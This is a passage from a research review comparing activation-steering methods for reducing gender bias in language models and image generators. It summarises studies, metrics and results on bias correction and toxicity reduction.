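Changing one bias could also make another worse. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested this on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They aimed each correction at one type of bias (gender, profession, race or religion), then measured all four types.

Their test set, StereoSet, gives an opening sentence and three possible continuations: one stereotyped, one that contradicts the stereotype and one unrelated. The stereotype preference, S, is the percentage of examples in which the model gives the stereotyped continuation a higher probability than the contradicting one, and 50 is ideal. The language score, L, is the percentage in which the model prefers at least one of the two meaningful continuations to the unrelated one. The combined score is

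L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

A model with L = 95 and S = 60 has a combined score of 76. If a correction lowers S to 55 but also lowers L to 80, the combined score falls to 72. The model is less stereotyped, but its score falls because it has become worse at recognising a sensible continuation.

Across 160 experiments, the combined score for the targeted bias improved significantly in 20.6% of cases. For biases that the correction did not target, the score worsened significantly in 31.5% of measurements. These figures pool four techniques, only two of which steer the model. Both remove the bias direction from the residual stream, one at the second-to-last layer and the other at the last five layers. Of the remaining two techniques, one adds instructions to the prompt and the other edits the model's weights.

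The steering techniques often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. Removing the direction at one layer lowered the stereotype preference for that bias in 35% of runs, and removing it at five layers lowered it in 42.5%. Prompt instructions lowered it in 45% of runs, and weight editing in 72.5%. A technique with only random effects would lower the preference in about half of its 40 runs, so neither form of steering did better than chance.

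The way Chand and colleagues built the vectors may explain part of this. They compared short phrases such as "He is" and "She is" at the final layer, then applied the result at earlier layers, where the same direction may mean something different. They also used one fixed strength and, unlike Cyberey and colleagues, did not search for the best layer. StereoSet has only 242 gender examples of this type and 78 for religion, so small changes in a model can shift the scores noticeably. The study is therefore weak evidence that well-made gender vectors must make other biases worse, though it does give good reason to measure those biases after any correction.

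### Changing the output without removing the information

A steered model may write "he" where it used to write "she", even though the text can still be identified from its internal vectors as being about a woman. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) measured both the change in wording and the gender information left in the vectors on Llama-2-7B.

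Researchers gave a language model short biographies and took the last token's vector just before the model converts it into word probabilities. They steered this vector toward the other gender, so a woman's biography should lead to words such as "he". Then they trained a probe, a classifier that reads internal vectors, to recover the person's original gender from the steered vector. They trained a second probe to recover the person's profession, which steering should not affect.

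Activation addition, the simplest method they tested, adds a fixed steering vector. Their own method uses a pair of small networks. An encoder compresses the model's vector into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the original vector from this code and a gender label. Training minimises

L = (rebuilding error) + λ · (dependence between the code and gender)

Penalising the code's dependence on gender pushes gender information out of it, so the decoder has to get that information from the label. To steer, the program encodes a woman's biography and decodes it with the label "male". The method is nonlinear because the change depends on the whole vector and does not follow one fixed direction.

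| Method | Output favours the other gender | Probe recovers original gender | Probe recovers profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Not given | 78.1% | 56.2% |
| Activation addition | 92.6% | 99.3% | 56.2% |
| Encoder and decoder | 99.2% | 63.3% | 49.5% |

Activation addition changed the preferred gender in 92.6% of cases, but it also made the original gender easier to recover than with no steering. A likely reason is that it pushed women's biographies toward "male" and men's toward "female". The two groups' vectors overlapped before steering. Large pushes in opposite directions would separate them, so a new probe could identify the women as the ones now far on the male side. Adding the same vector to every biography would not have made the original gender easier to recover, but it would not have removed any information either.

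The encoder and decoder did better on both measures of gender. They still left some information about gender, since 63.3% is probably better than guessing (54% of the biographies in the dataset are of men). They also removed some information about profession, and accuracy there fell by 6.7 points. Gender and profession are related in real biographies, so removing one may also remove some of the other.

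Whether the remaining gender information matters depends on how the vector is used. If the model only uses it to choose between "he" and "she", changing the output is enough. But if an employer's program uses the same vector to rank job applicants, it could still treat women and men differently, even though the text no longer shows a bias. Adding a vector at a middle layer has a similar weakness, because the later layers can use whatever gender information is left.

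Anyone who knows a fixed vector can also undo it by subtracting it, but compression into a smaller code has no exact reverse. Simai and colleagues showed this with toxic language in another model, Qwen2.5-7B. MiMiC, a method that matches the average and spread of two groups, reduced the accuracy of a toxicity probe from 86.8% to 71.3%, and reversing it raised accuracy back to 84.9%. With the encoder and decoder, accuracy stayed at 77.1%.

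The reverse problem occurred with DebiasVL in image generation, where reducing the gender information in FLUX's CLIP vector left every nurse a woman.

### Longer text and larger models

Most of these results come from tests with a single word or a multiple-choice answer. Longer text usually requires steering at every token, and small errors can add up. Simai and colleagues tested this by having Llama-2-7B continue the biographies for 40 tokens. They measured fluency by perplexity, which is lower, and therefore better, when the unsteered model assigns the text a higher probability.

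| Method | First word favours the other gender | Perplexity | Words for the other / original gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | Not given | 2.28 | 27 / 13 |
| Activation addition | 92.6% | 2.36 | 32 / 3 |
| Encoder and decoder, whole vector replaced | 99.2% | 8.97 | 8 / 0 |
| Encoder and decoder, only the difference added | 94.8% | 2.65 | 51 / 0 |

Replacing the whole vector made the text much less fluent, because the decoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly. The researchers therefore also decoded each vector once with each gender label, multiplied the difference between the two results by 1.5, and added it to the original vector. This kept the text fluent and removed all words for the original gender. However, the 63.3% result for recovering gender comes from the version that replaces the whole vector. The fluent version only adds to the original vector, so it probably keeps much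 more of the gender information.

The word counts are small, and they are somewhat odd because even the unsteered text had more words for the other gender than for the original one. The experiment also tested whether steering could switch gender, which is different from reducing a model's bias.

FairSteer provides the broadest evidence on bias in longer text. Li and colleagues had the six models continue 400 passages, some openly hostile, about four kinds of social group, adding up to 512 tokens to each. GPT-4 rated the bias in each text from 0 to 99. FairSteer lowered the average rating from 20.8 to 18.5, with reductions ranging from 0.2 points on Llama-3-8B to 6.1 on Vicuna-13B. The reductions are modest compared with the gains on multiple-choice questions, and an automatic toxicity score rose slightly for two of the models. The ratings again cover more than gender.

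*Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (Dubey, 2025) gives only three example completions, all from GPT-2-large, a model from 2019. One steered text still includes the claim that "women should always allow the men to start". Another begins with "recruiting Afghan", which makes little sense after the prompt "Women are not suitable for". These examples do not support Dubey's view that the method is successful.

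Longer text can also contain biases that a pronoun test would miss. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) had GPT-4 rewrite 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters in two styles, one with features that linguists associate with women, such as "maybe", "isn't it?" and "we" instead of "I", and one without them. For emails and job applications, the women-associated style generally led models to write less formal text in simpler language. Asking the model to sign off with a woman's or a man's name made no difference, so a test that only swapped names would have found no bias.

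Van Koevering and Field also tried steering Llama-3.2-3B at layer 5. Steering toward the women-associated style produced more hedging, as intended, but the text was coherent only within a narrow range of steering strengths. They suggest the style shares its internal representation with other features the model needs for coherent writing. Changing the style of the output also does not ensure that people get equally good letters however they phrase their requests.

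None of these experiments steered a model with more than 13 billion parameters, and all the steered models date from 2024 or earlier. Outside researchers cannot access the internal vectors of commercial systems such as ChatGPT, but they can access those of larger open models. Larger models might tolerate steering better, since Chand and colleagues found that corrections generally damaged the language scores of smaller models more. However, their comparison between 1 and 7 billion parameters is a weak basis for predicting the effects on much larger models.

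## Studies that use one steering method on both images and text

Text and image researchers have borrowed the arithmetic behind steering from each other for more than a decade. Early work on word vectors showed that adding and subtracting them could solve some analogies. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction among such vectors, and their finding later inspired image methods such as Embedding Arithmetic. Image researchers had also found directions of their own by 2016, the best known of which makes a generated face smile. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) credit both the smile directions and the word arithmetic as forerunners of activation addition, the fixed-vector method that Simai and colleagues later used for comparison.

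Activation addition needs only two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It runs a language model on both, subtracts the internal vectors for "Hate" from those for "Love" at one layer, and adds the difference to the vectors of the user's prompt. With a vector for "weddings", GPT-2-XL wrote about weddings in over 90% of its completions, up from about 2%. Toxic language was harder to change. The average toxicity of text from OPT, an open model from Meta, fell from 0.134 to 0.112, and the text became noticeably less fluent.

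Image researchers then borrowed the method back. *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Butt, Skierś and colleagues, 2026) lists several image methods that came directly from language-model steering, including one from a team led by Gaintseva, who later developed EquiSteer. Both kinds of model allow the same arithmetic, but this does not show that it corrects the same bias in both, and very few studies have tried one procedure on both.

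### Activation Transport

The closest thing to a direct test comes from Apple. Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, applied one steering method, Activation Transport, to two language models and two image generators. It works as follows:

1. The program runs the model on source examples, such as toxic sentences, and on target examples, such as harmless ones. It records the internal numbers, called activations, and averages each one over the tokens of a sentence or the positions in a picture.
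2. For each activation separately, it sorts the source values and the target values and pairs them in order, lowest with lowest.
3. It fits a straight line that turns the source values into the target values as closely as possible.
4. It repeats this layer by layer, with the corrections to earlier layers already in place.
5. When the model runs, each activation moves some fraction of the way to its new value.

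With ã and b̃ for the sorted source and target values after subtracting their averages ā and b̄, the line is

T(a) = ω·a + β, where ω = Σ ã·b̃ / Σ ã² and β = b̄ − ω·ā

(The paper has b̃² in the denominator, apparently a misprint, because that would not give the closest fit.) The strength λ runs from 0 to 1:

new activation = (1 − λ)·a + λ·T(a)

Suppose an activation takes the values 1, 2 and 3 on the source examples and 4, 6 and 8 on the target examples. With ω = 2 and β = 2, the line reproduces the target values exactly. Ordinary steering is the special case in which ω = 1. It adds the difference between the averages, which is 4, and gives 5, 6 and 7. These values have the right average but too narrow a spread.

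The table gives the main results at full strength.

| Task | Model | Before | After | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Gemma2-2B | 4.17% | 0.56% | 1.8 points on MMLU |
| Toxic continuations | Llama3-8B | 5.80% | 1.35% | 0.8 points on MMLU |
| Truthful answers | Gemma2-2B | 21.1% | 26.0% | 1.6 points on MMLU |
| Truthful answers | Llama3-8B | 25.5% | 33.2% | 0.6 points on MMLU |
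| Pictures in the chosen style | SDXL | about 12% | about 95% | about 20% of the match to the original prompt |

The styles included anime, cyberpunk and watercolour. In another image test, the method removed things explicitly excluded in the prompt, such as a pink elephant, which SDXL and FLUX tend to draw anyway. In text, it also made Gemma2-2B write about seven chosen concepts. With steering at full strength, a second language model judged the concept to be present in 87% of the sentences.

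None of the main experiments concerned gender. They show that the method transfers between images and text, but not that a gender correction does. The experiments also used different tasks for the two kinds of model. The most similar tasks were adding a concept to text and adding a style to images, but their success rates came from different judges.

The results do support one practical form of transfer. Activation Transport worked best at or near λ = 1 in both language and image models, so its strength didn't have to be retuned. ITI, an older method that adds a fixed vector, needed different strengths. For toxicity it needed 8 on Gemma2-2B and 3 on Llama3-8B, and for styles it needed 2 on SDXL and 1 on FLUX. The strength needed for gender vectors also varies, and on FLUX, steering images of nurses took about twice the strength that images of carpenters did.

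Other language-model methods failed partly or completely on image models. Rodríguez and colleagues found that activation addition could not be applied to their image models. AURA, which weakens the activations that respond to toxic text, cut toxicity by a factor of two to three in language models but produced only noisy images. ITI could add styles after they adapted it for images, but it failed to remove unwanted objects. A method's success in one kind of model is therefore a poor guide to its success in the other, even for tasks that don't involve gender.

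A researcher could use Activation Transport on gender by fitting one map from "a nurse" to "a male nurse" and another from "a nurse" to "a female nurse", then choosing between them at random. Because the method fits one map for all positions in a picture, it would probably push everyone in a group toward the same gender, as Embedding Arithmetic does.

### Later methods from 2025 and 2026

Apple's next version, LinEAS, trains the maps for all layers together, so that training accounts for how a correction at one layer affects later layers. In *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025) trained the maps on only 32 toxic and 32 harmless sentences. On a hard set of prompts, the share of toxic continuations from Gemma2-2B fell from 13.4% to 4.0% with LinEAS and to 7.8% with the earlier method. The two methods were closer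 on three other models, and the earlier one did slightly better on DeepSeek-7B.

The image experiments again tested styles. Ten people compared versions of 100 pictures and preferred those from LinEAS 63% of the time. The other votes were split between Activation Transport and ITI. The automatic style scores hardly differed (0.30 against 0.29), so they would not have shown most of the difference people noticed.

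LinEAS also made it easier to combine two corrections, which matters because steering race and gender together weakened the effect on gender in FLUX. When LinEAS added two concepts to Gemma2-2B at once, both appeared in 19% of the texts, compared with 1.3% for Activation Transport. However, 19% is still low, and asking for both concepts in the prompt achieved 17%.

A third method from researchers at Apple and the Autonomous University of Barcelona adds a gate, which decides how strongly to steer each token or part of a picture. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, train a simple classifier at each layer to estimate how much a vector h resembles the unwanted examples. With g for that estimate, between 0 and 1,

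new vector = (1 − g)·h + g·T(h)

FairSteer's detector and EquiSteer's check for gendered prompts serve a similar purpose. On Qwen2.5-7B, a plain steering vector reduced toxicity from 29.4% to 14.2%, and adding the gate reduced it to 9.8%. In the image experiment, the researchers avoided offensive content by having the model blur pictures of harmless things, such as bananas and castles. Steering blurred every picture until the gate was added, which kept pictures of other things mostly sharp. However, the gate usually failed to locate the banana within a picture. A gate for gender would have to locate its target more reliably in pictures of several people.

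Work outside Apple shows that a borrowed method can need substantial redesign. *SHIFT* (Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov, 2026) adapts language-model steering to remove unwanted content from images made by FLUX. An earlier image method steered the cross-attention layers, which FLUX does not have, so *SHIFT* steers the text vectors as they leave each block of the network. On 4,703 prompts chosen to provoke inappropriate pictures, a detector's count of exposed body parts fell from 612 to 105. Steering vectors computed on the fast version of FLUX also worked on the slower version it was derived from, but this shows transfer only between two closely related models.

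The newest method borrowed from language-model research steers along a curve instead of a straight line. Other researchers had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so no single direction leads from each day to the next. Butt and colleagues looked for similar curves in FLUX, using attributes with five levels, such as age and curliness of hair. The middle levels lay off the straight line between the extremes, and steering along a fitted curve produced more realistic intermediate pictures. Using a curve may matter little when the aim is to reach "male" or "female", but it could matter for depicting androgynous people.

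None of these four papers tests gender bias in its main experiments. Developers of general steering methods seem to prefer testing on toxicity and style, which have ready-made classifiers and an obvious direction of improvement.

### One gender correction for captions and pictures

There is a method that researchers have tested on gender in both kinds of output. Jung, Jang and Wang (2024), in *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, call it SFID. It changes internal vectors while the model runs, so it counts as steering, but it overwrites numbers instead of adding a direction:

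1. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, learns to predict gender from a model's internal vectors.
2. The program picks the 50 numbers in the vector that contribute most to the prediction.
3. It finds examples whose gender the classifier is unsure about and averages their values for those 50 numbers.
4. Whenever the model runs, the program replaces the 50 numbers with these averages.

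Jung and colleagues applied this to two models that write captions for photographs, CLIP-CAP and BLIP, and to two image generators, SDXL and CoDi. For captions, the bias measure is based on how often the caption gives the wrong gender. With M for the overall error rate and M_F and M_M for the rates on women and men,

composite error = √(M² + (M_F − M_M)²)

They used the same formula for pictures from prompts that state a gender, such as "a photo of a man who works as a nurse". For neutral prompts, they generated ten pictures for each of 83 professions and averaged the share of the more common gender.

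| Output | Model | Measure | Before | With SFID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | CLIP-CAP | Composite error | 3.24 | 3.12 |
| Captions | BLIP | Composite error | 2.26 | 1.88 |
| Pictures, gender stated | SDXL | Composite error | 4.42 | 1.97 |
| Pictures, gender stated | CoDi | Composite error | 6.85 | 6.22 |
| Pictures, neutral prompt | SDXL | More common gender | 83.3% | 81.6% |
| Pictures, neutral prompt | CoDi | More common gender | 84.9% | 82.2% |

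The caption scores have an uncertainty of 1.3 to 1.8 points, so neither improvement is distinguishable from chance. Caption quality also fell slightly. For neutral prompts on SDXL, the change amounts to 14 of 830 pictures. A generator that chose each gender by coin toss would have a skew of about 62% on sets of ten, and SFID closed about 8% of the gap between the original model and that level. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that the skew remains high. SFID clearly succeeded only in making SDXL's pictures show the gender the user asked for more often, which is useful but doesn't correct the model's default.

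SFID used the same number of replaced values and the same threshold for "unsure" throughout, but much else differed. The classifier learned from photographs of faces when it corrected vectors from pictures, and from written biographies when it corrected vectors from text. SFID also changed different parts of different models. The definition of bias changed too, because a caption describes a real person whose gender is on record, while a neutral prompt has no correct answer. A caption that says "a person on a surfboard" counts as correct whoever is in the photograph, but a generated picture of a surfer can't leave out gender in this way.

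Results for the rival methods in the same study suggest that transfer shouldn't be assumed. DeAR, which trains a small network to hide gender from a classifier, narrowed the gap between errors on men and women in CLIP-CAP's captions from 2.20 to 1.58 points. But on SDXL it made nearly every picture show the same gender. DebiasVL barely changed SDXL's gender skew on gender-neutral prompts and raised the share of pictures that contradicted a stated gender from 2% to 43%.

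*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that applies the same formula to CLIP's vectors for text and pictures. For a prompt such as "a photo of a doctor", the formula shrinks the part of the vector that lies along the difference between "male doctor" and "female doctor", but keeps some of it so that the meaning does not change too much. The paper uses the method to classify, search for and generate pictures, but not to steer a model that writes text, so it is a limited test of whether steering methods transfer to language models.

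### Models that describe pictures in words

Chatbots that accept pictures are an intermediate case. They write text, but part of their input comes from an image encoder.

In *Debias your Large Multi-Modal Model at Test-Time*, Ratzlaff, Olson and colleagues (2024) tried to stop two multimodal models, LLaVA-1.5 and Llama-3.2-Vision, from mentioning people's gender, race, age or body type unprompted. They averaged the internal vectors for pictures and questions that provoke such remarks and subtracted the average for ordinary inputs. They then removed the resulting direction at every layer, using the same operation that Cyberey and colleagues used to remove the gender component in language models. A second version, which needs no examples, slightly alters the encoded picture to make the model more likely to use words such as "woman", then removes the direction of the resulting change in the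 internal vectors.

Ratzlaff and colleagues report that both versions reduced such mentions without harming fluency or accuracy. Asking the model to rewrite its answer without bias was less reliable. On LLaVA-1.5, this roughly doubled the number of gendered phrases for two collections of pictures and more than halved it for a third. But mentioning gender less often is a different goal from assigning it fairly, since a model could describe every doctor as "the doctor" and still write "he" when it needed a pronoun.

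Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *debiaSAE*, steered PaliGemma 2 as it chose between captions with "his" and "her" for pictures of people at work. PaliGemma 2 combines Gemma 2, a text-only model, with an image encoder, and the researchers steered it using sparse autoencoders from Gemma 2. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's vector into many features, most of which are zero at any moment. Each feature has a short description of what activates it, and the researchers picked 12 whose descriptions mentioned fairness or gender equity.

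| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worker with an object | 58.2% | 69.2% | −0.75 | −0.60 |
| A worker with another person | 61.7% | 64.9% | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| One worker, misleading prompt | 52.4% | 67.8% | −0.85 | 0.36 |

The gap is accuracy on women minus accuracy on men. If the pictures are split about evenly between men and women, the unsteered model (first row) was right for roughly 95% of the men and 21% of the women, so it usually chose "his". Steering raised the figure for women to about 39%. In the last row, where the prompt stated the wrong gender, steering reversed the bias.

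All three results come from steering the same feature, but the first two use the lowest setting the researchers tried and the last uses the highest. A feature that represented fairness should help in only one direction. This one probably influences the choice of pronoun in some other way, and the researchers probably kept whichever of many settings scored best. The test shows that a direction found in a text-only model can affect gender in a model that reads pictures. However, PaliGemma 2 contains that text-only model, so the result is only weak evidence about models trained separately.

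*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a diagnostic test that runs a model on a prompt and on the same prompt with the gender reversed, then blends the internal vectors from the two runs at one layer. FairFlow used a similar exchange between runs to find its hub layers in FLUX. Applying the blending test to an image generator and a language model would show whether gender depends on a few layers in both.

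### What a decisive comparison would hold fixed

No published study steers gender in both an image generator and a language model that answers an ordinary text prompt, and measures both in the same way. The necessary methods and models exist, and an experiment with open models would not be expensive. It would need to fix four things.

Embedding Arithmetic changes a single vector that summarises the prompt. Most language models have no such vector, so researchers would have to specify which parts of the method a language-model version must keep. They could reasonably average the differences between gendered and neutral prompts over ten occupations, draw a gender at random for each output, and add the matching vector. They could also search for the best layer and strength in both models, provided that both searches use the same number of trials and a separate set of occupations. Many text methods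 remove gender instead of adding it, so the experiment should try both operations in both models to avoid mistaking a difference between adding and removing for a difference between images and text.

Both models should get prompts about the same occupations, with equal numbers of male-dominated and female-dominated ones. The steering vectors should be computed from other occupations. The prompts should also match, for example "a photo of a nurse at work" for the image model and "Write a short story about a nurse at work" for the language model.

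**The definition of bias.** The deviation ratio for each job would work for both images and text, with an even split as the reference. It should cover only gendered outputs, with the share of neutral ones reported next to it, because a language model can lower the ratio by writing "they" more often. Suppose a model writes "he" 90% of the time and "she" 10%, and steering changes this to 45% "he", 5% "she" and 50% "they". The difference between "he" and "she" halves, from 80 points to 40, but "he" still makes up 90% of the gendered outputs. Sampling 100 stories and 100 pictures per job would give both measurements the same chance error, about 0.08 for a balanced model. Reading the probabilities of "he" and "she" directly would remove that error from the text results but not the image results.

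A comparison of steering methods needs a limit on lost quality, because strong steering can always remove a bias by ruining the output. In the LinEAS tests, a plain steering vector applied at every layer cut DeepSeek-7B's toxic continuations to 0.3%, but the model could no longer write sensible text. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues set a good example by comparing language-model methods at the strongest setting that raised perplexity by no more than 5% and lowered MMLU by no more than 3%. They also plotted results at every strength. Perplexity has no equivalent for pictures, so a comparison across text and images would need a shared test, such as asking a judge whether the story or picture is still about a nurse.

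Two controls would make the result easier to interpret. Steering with a random vector of the same length would show how much of the change comes from simply disturbing the model, and adding a randomly chosen gender to the prompt would show whether steering works better than this simpler method. It would be best to test one model that produces both text and images, because two separate models also differ in their training data. CoDi can produce both, but Jung and colleagues tested only its images.

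## Theoretical reasons for and against transfer

Without a direct test of one gender correction on both pictures and ordinary text, the likelihood of transfer has to be judged by how similar image generators and language models are. Both seem to store some concepts as directions, both mostly use transformers, and some newer image generators use a language model to draw pictures. These similarities favour transfer, but several differences between pictures and text count against it. Researchers have tested parts of this argument, mostly in one kind of model at a time, and the rest is inferred.

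### The linear representation hypothesis

Adding a vector for a concept changes a model's output predictably only if the concept corresponds to a direction in the model's vector space. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. The strong version, that every concept a network uses is a direction, is false, because language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee, Canby and colleagues point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that the weak version, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover.

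Lee and colleagues therefore want narrower claims, each about one model, one place in the model, one concept and one dataset. They also separate two questions that researchers often conflate: whether a linear formula can recover the concept from the vectors, and whether the model uses the corresponding direction, so that changing it changes the output to match. A probe that predicts gender from a layer's vectors addresses only the first question. Steering depends on the model using the direction, and transfer requires this in both models.

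There is good evidence that language models represent the gender difference between words as a common direction. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, including male to female and English to French. They took pairs of words such as "king" and "queen" and compared the differences between the vectors the model uses to score possible next words. The differences pointed in a common direction for every concept except the one linking things to their parts.

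They then used the male-to-female direction to steer the model's final vector for the prompt "Long live the". At α = 0.2, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word, and at 0.4 "king" was no longer in the top five. Across a set of such prompts, the steering changed gender without affecting capitalization ("king" versus "King").

The result is this clean partly because the last step of a language model is itself linear. With h for the final vector and u for the vector of a possible next word,

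log [P(queen) / P(king)] = h · (u_queen − u_king)

Adding αv to h therefore changes the log odds in exact proportion to α. This is not guaranteed at earlier layers, where the rest of the network still processes the change, or in a diffusion model, which has no such last step. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) traces the linear structure to how language models learn to predict the next token. It notes that related work on diffusion models relies heavily on the score, a quantity closely tied to the network's estimate of the noise. An argument for directions in one kind of model therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

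Even within language models, the theory covers the last layer, while steering usually works best in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

"Gender" can also refer to different concepts. A direction that turns "king" into "queen" applies to words whose gender is fixed, and may not control which gender a model assumes for a nurse. Contrasting phrases may differ in more than gender, a problem that *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) raises for pairs of words. For instance, "a male nurse" differs from "a nurse" in gender, but it is also a less common phrase.

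### Transformers and shared models

FLUX and nearly all current language models are transformers, networks in which each layer updates a vector for each text token or image patch. A steering vector can be added to these vectors in both kinds of model.

Steering can also have broad effects in both image and language models. In *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026) studied six image models that other teams had improved with reinforcement learning, for example to draw requested words correctly. They froze each original model and added vectors to its layers, using the same vectors for every prompt. This recovered 90.0% to 96.3% of the improvement. They also cite work on language models in which trained steering vectors matched or nearly matched full reinforcement learning on mathematics.

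None of these improvements concerned gender, and the vectors had to be trained. When Meral and colleagues instead averaged the differences between the original and improved models' internal vectors, they recovered only 12% to 79% of the gain. The plain averages in Embedding Arithmetic may therefore work less well inside a language model's layers than on CLIP's single vector.

Transfer would be most direct in a model that produces both text and images, such as GPT-4o, which has OpenAI's 4o image generation built in. Judging from this design, if the same layers process words and pieces of images, a steering vector added to those layers could affect both. But gender could still have separate directions for text and images within shared layers, because a story indicates a nurse's gender with a few words, while a picture shows it through hair, face and clothes.

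### When a single direction should fail

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) measured how often the averaging method goes wrong in text. Braun tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, Braun averaged the differences between the model's vectors for 250 pairs of opposite answers, then added the result at layer 13 while the model answered 500 new questions. The vectors worked on average, but they moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

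Two properties of the training examples predicted the failures. The first is disagreement among the differences. If they point in different directions, they partly cancel when averaged. With d for the individual differences and s for their average, the steering vector, the ratio

average length of d / length of s

is 1 when all the differences point the same way and grows as they disagree. It was around 2 for the sets that steered best and above 4 for those that steered worst. If all the differences had the same length, these ratios would mean an average cosine with the steering vector of about 0.5 and below 0.25.

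The second is overlap. Braun measured how far apart the two kinds of answer lie along the steering vector, compared with their spread:

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

A low d′ means that many examples of one answer lie among examples of the other, so adding the same fixed vector cannot work for all of them. In one example from a set where steering worked poorly, a different linear direction still separated the two answers completely. A concept can therefore be easy to read from a model's vectors but hard to change by adding the average difference between the vectors for the two answers.

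Braun tried seven kinds of training prompts, but none solved the problem or was clearly best, although their vectors pointed in quite different directions (cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86).

These are correlations in one model from 2023, and the questions mostly concern an assistant's personality and attitudes. Applied to gender, the correlations suggest that a single direction should work when it contrasts explicit gender words, because "female doctor" differs from "doctor" in much the same way that "female mechanic" differs from "mechanic". A direction that contrasts stereotyped text with its opposite should fail, because the contrast goes from "she" to "he" for a nurse and from "he" to "she" for a mechanic, so the average is close to zero.

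The same reasoning may explain why plain differences between two runs had no effect in FairFlow's experiments on Stable Diffusion 3, though Chen and colleagues did not report whether those differences were inconsistent with one another. Both of Braun's measures take little compute, so a team could calculate them for gender in an image generator and a language model before steering either one.

### One word after another

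Embedding Arithmetic changes the prompt's vector once, and every denoising step then uses the changed vector. A language model generates each word based on the text so far, including its own output, so once it has written "she" for a nurse, the next pronoun is likely to be "she" as well.

Diffusion models and language models both build each step on the output of earlier steps, and both can settle gender early. However, a diffusion model can still revise any part of the picture at a later denoising step, while a language model doesn't change words it has already generated.

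This could make text easier to steer. A push that lasts only until the first gendered word might be enough, because the rest of the story would match it. But a correction at every token could do harm. At the extreme, it would make "he" and "she" equally likely at each pronoun, regardless of what came before. Four pronouns for the same nurse would then all match only 12.5% of the time. Both predictions are inferences, and real corrections are rarely so complete, but a method that removes gender from every vector also removes information the model needs to keep a character's gender consistent.

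The cost of steering throughout a text has been measured for toxic language. Simai and colleagues pushed the final vector from toxic toward harmless at each token in Qwen2.5-7B:

| Steering strength | Toxicity | Perplexity | Similarity to the prompt's topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.163 | 3.44 | 0.387 |
| 1 | 0.074 | 3.81 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 4.77 | 0.303 |
| 3 | 0.018 | 6.86 | 0.263 |

At the highest steering strength, toxicity almost disappeared, but perplexity doubled and the text drifted well off topic. Gender steering may need less strength, since it often has to change only a few words.

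### Text can leave gender out

Unlike most realistic pictures of a person, a sentence can avoid gender by using "they" or repeating "the nurse". Balancing "he" and "she" does not by itself produce this neutral wording. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 70%, "she" 10% and "they" 20%. Steering equalizes "he" and "she" by lowering the log probability of "he" and raising that of "she" by the same amount. After rescaling so that the three probabilities add up to 100%, "he" and "she" each have about 36% and "they" has 27%. Making "they" the usual choice would require a different steering direction.

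A direction for neutral wording is possible in theory. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) extended the linear account to concepts with no natural opposite, such as whether a text is about an animal. In practice, though, neutral wording has been hard to control.

*Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (You, Nikeghbal and Diesner, 2026) looked for neurons (single numbers inside a layer) that respond mainly to masculine, feminine or neutral sentences. It asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to rewrite sentences in one of the three forms and switched off the neurons tied to the other two. Two models and two datasets gave four tests of each form. The share of masculine or feminine words rose in all eight tests that aimed for it, but by less than one percentage point.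 The share of neutral words rose in only one of four tests.

The prompt had already asked for neutral wording, which may have left little room for improvement. Switching off neurons is also different from adding a vector. Still, the result does not support the assumption that neutral text lies halfway between masculine and feminine text, and that removing a gender component would therefore produce it.

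### Balance and equal treatment

Random steering works for pictures because the goal is a balanced set. But when a language model makes decisions about people, fairness often means giving identical cases the same answer.

Suppose a model judges loan applications, and 10% of its decisions depend on whether a program steers it toward "male" or "female". Choosing the direction at random for each application would give men and women the same approval rate on average, other things being equal. But two identical applications would receive different decisions 5% of the time, and a rejected applicant could reapply and hope for a better draw.

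Removing the gender component would treat identical applications alike. Running the model once in each direction and averaging the two predictions would too, but would take twice the compute. This argument rests on definitions of fairness, not on an experiment. It also implies that the best operation for text may be one that works badly for images, as removing gender did for nurses on FLUX.

Whether the objection holds depends on the task. A request for a story about a nurse is much like a request for a picture of one, and a random gender would be acceptable in either.

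### Finding one person in a text

A mask can confine steering to one person in an image because that person occupies one region. In a text, a person may be referred to by a job title, a name and several pronouns in different places, and some sentences reveal gender only by implication.

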